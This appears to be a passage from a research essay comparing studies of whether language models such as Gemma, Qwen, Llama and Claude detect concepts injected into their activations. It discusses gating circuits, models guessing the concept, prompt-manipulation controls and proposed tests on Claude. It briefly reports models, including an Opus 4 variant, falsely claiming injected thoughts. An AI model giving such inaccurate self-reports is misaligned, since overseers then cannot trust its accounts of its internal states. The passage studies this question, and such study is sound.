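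A few results from other models would fit that reading. Llama-3.3-70B said "yes" less often after an injection when given the explanatory document. So did Qwen2.5-Coder-32B when given a poetic document, which had raised its probability of "yes" to 47% before any injection. Perhaps an injection weakens whichever answer the model was going to give, which looks like detection only if that answer was "No". This can't fully explain the results, because injections hardly changed Qwen's answers to plain factual questions, though they changed its answers to confusing ones, such as whether snakes have eyelids, by up to 26 percentage points.

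A model's detection rate is also a poor measure of how well it could detect injections. Macar and colleagues trained a single vector that, when added to the output of one MLP in Gemma, raised detection of new concepts by 75 percentage points without causing false positives.

### Something unusual, or bread?

Lederman and Mahowald offer an alternative to the idea that models perceive the injected concept. On their account, the models detect that something is unusual without identifying what it is, and then guess. They sometimes name the right concept because the injection still makes the models more likely to produce the word for it.

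When Qwen3-235B claimed an injection but named the wrong concept, it said "apple" 75% of the time. "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21%. Wrong guesses tended to be concrete, pleasant and common words, regardless of the injected concept. They came about 12 words into the reply, whereas correct names came after 15 to 43 words, depending on the layer. When Lederman and Mahowald stopped the injection at the end of the prompt, Qwen detected about as many injections as before but mentioned the concept much less often in most of the middle and later layers.

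They compare this to an influential theory of human introspection, in which people notice a change in themselves and then make up an explanation, and they still count it as introspection. Their controls pose a more serious challenge to detection itself. At many layers, an injection made Qwen just as likely to say that another model had received a thought. Even where it made this mistake less often, Qwen sometimes claimed to feel that it had hands (29% of the time in one setting), or agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow (16%). It reported its own injections more often than that, so some detection remains after these comparisons. But Lederman and Mahowald have lost confidence in an earlier conclusion that the models have direct access to their own states, because a longer prompt about the model itself reduced detection about as much as the prompt about another model had.

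The circuit in Gemma fits their account quite well. Different concepts activate different evidence carriers, but these converge on the same gates, which would lose most of the information about which concept was injected. Resetting the gates also had little effect on naming. When the team wrote the beginning of the reply, Gemma named the right concept 57.7% of the time normally and 46.2% after the reset.

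Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found more information about the concept than one might expect on this account. They removed the vector, then asked Qwen2.5-Coder-32B to choose the injected concept from a shuffled, numbered list of nine. Under the best prompt, its late layers carried 1.66 bits of information about the right choice, out of a possible 3.17. The model identified "programming" almost every time but never identified "cats" or "bread." Prompts that improved detection also tended to improve identification in this model, though not in the two larger ones. Lederman and Mahowald answer that traces of an injection can persist without the model recognizing them, and Pearson-Vogel and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

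Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, doubt that the models are detecting injections specifically. They added trials in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept, without directly changing its activations. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B often reported an injected thought in these trials too. Even when the models were given the option of answering that someone had manipulated the prompt, they could not reliably distinguish prompt manipulation from injection. Singh and colleagues conclude that the models may be reacting to anything irregular. They note that a rule that reports an intervention whenever an activation is unusually large could pass the original test without being introspection.

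*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* replies that noticing an internal change is introspection, provided that the model's report depends on the change through an internal process and doesn't directly translate it into words. The dispute is partly about what "introspection" means. For claims about larger models, the practical difference is that these experiments support "the model can notice that its activations are unusual", but not "the model knows that someone has edited them".

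### What the Gemma circuit shows about Claude

The circuit shows that some language model can detect an injected concept by this kind of mechanism, which is the weakest of the three conclusions people draw from small models. A "yes" after an injection therefore doesn't have to come from a vector that happens to point toward "yes". The circuit doesn't show that Claude has gates and evidence carriers.

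Claude and Gemma have some similarities. The base models of both failed the test, and injection worked best at about 60% of Gemma's depth and two-thirds of Opus 4.1's. Lindsey's experiments with other vectors offer a more specific clue. Subtracting a concept's vector was about as effective as adding one, at a suitable strength. This is what one would expect from gates that fall whether a vector is added or subtracted. If the vectors simply pushed Claude toward "yes", subtracting one should push it toward "no". Random vectors were less effective, and even strong injections of them led Claude to notice something in only 9 of 100 trials, so Claude doesn't seem to respond to the size of a change alone. Still, other mechanisms could respond to changes in both directions, including the attention heads found in fine-tuned models.

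The open models may be more useful for showing which controls Claude still needs. Lindsey used unrelated questions to rule out a general bias toward answering "yes". Qwen3-235B passed a similar test almost perfectly, with the clearest exception being a question about whether it had a special interest in fruits. But it agreed with false claims when they had the same format as the question about injected thoughts. Claude could have a similar bias, which unrelated questions would not reveal. Claude may also be guessing. A version of Opus 4 that Anthropic had trained to avoid refusals sometimes claimed an injection when there was none, and it most often named "apple" and "elephant".

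Singh and colleagues used open models because researchers outside Anthropic can't run such experiments on the model Lindsey tested. Anthropic could repeat the Singh group's trials with misleading prompts on Claude, and could ask Claude, while a concept is being injected, whether another model has received a thought.

Anthropic could also look for the circuit in Claude. Macar and colleagues traced the gates only in an open model, and Lindsey did not try to establish the mechanism in Claude. The method exists, since Anthropic has already built transcoders for Claude 3.5 Haiku. With transcoders for Opus 4.1, its researchers could search for features that promote "No" and become less active when a concept is injected in either direction, then reset those features during an injection. If Claude stopped reporting the injection, it would be relying on something like Gemma's gates. If it kept reporting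 injections at the same rate, the explanation found in Gemma would not apply to Claude.
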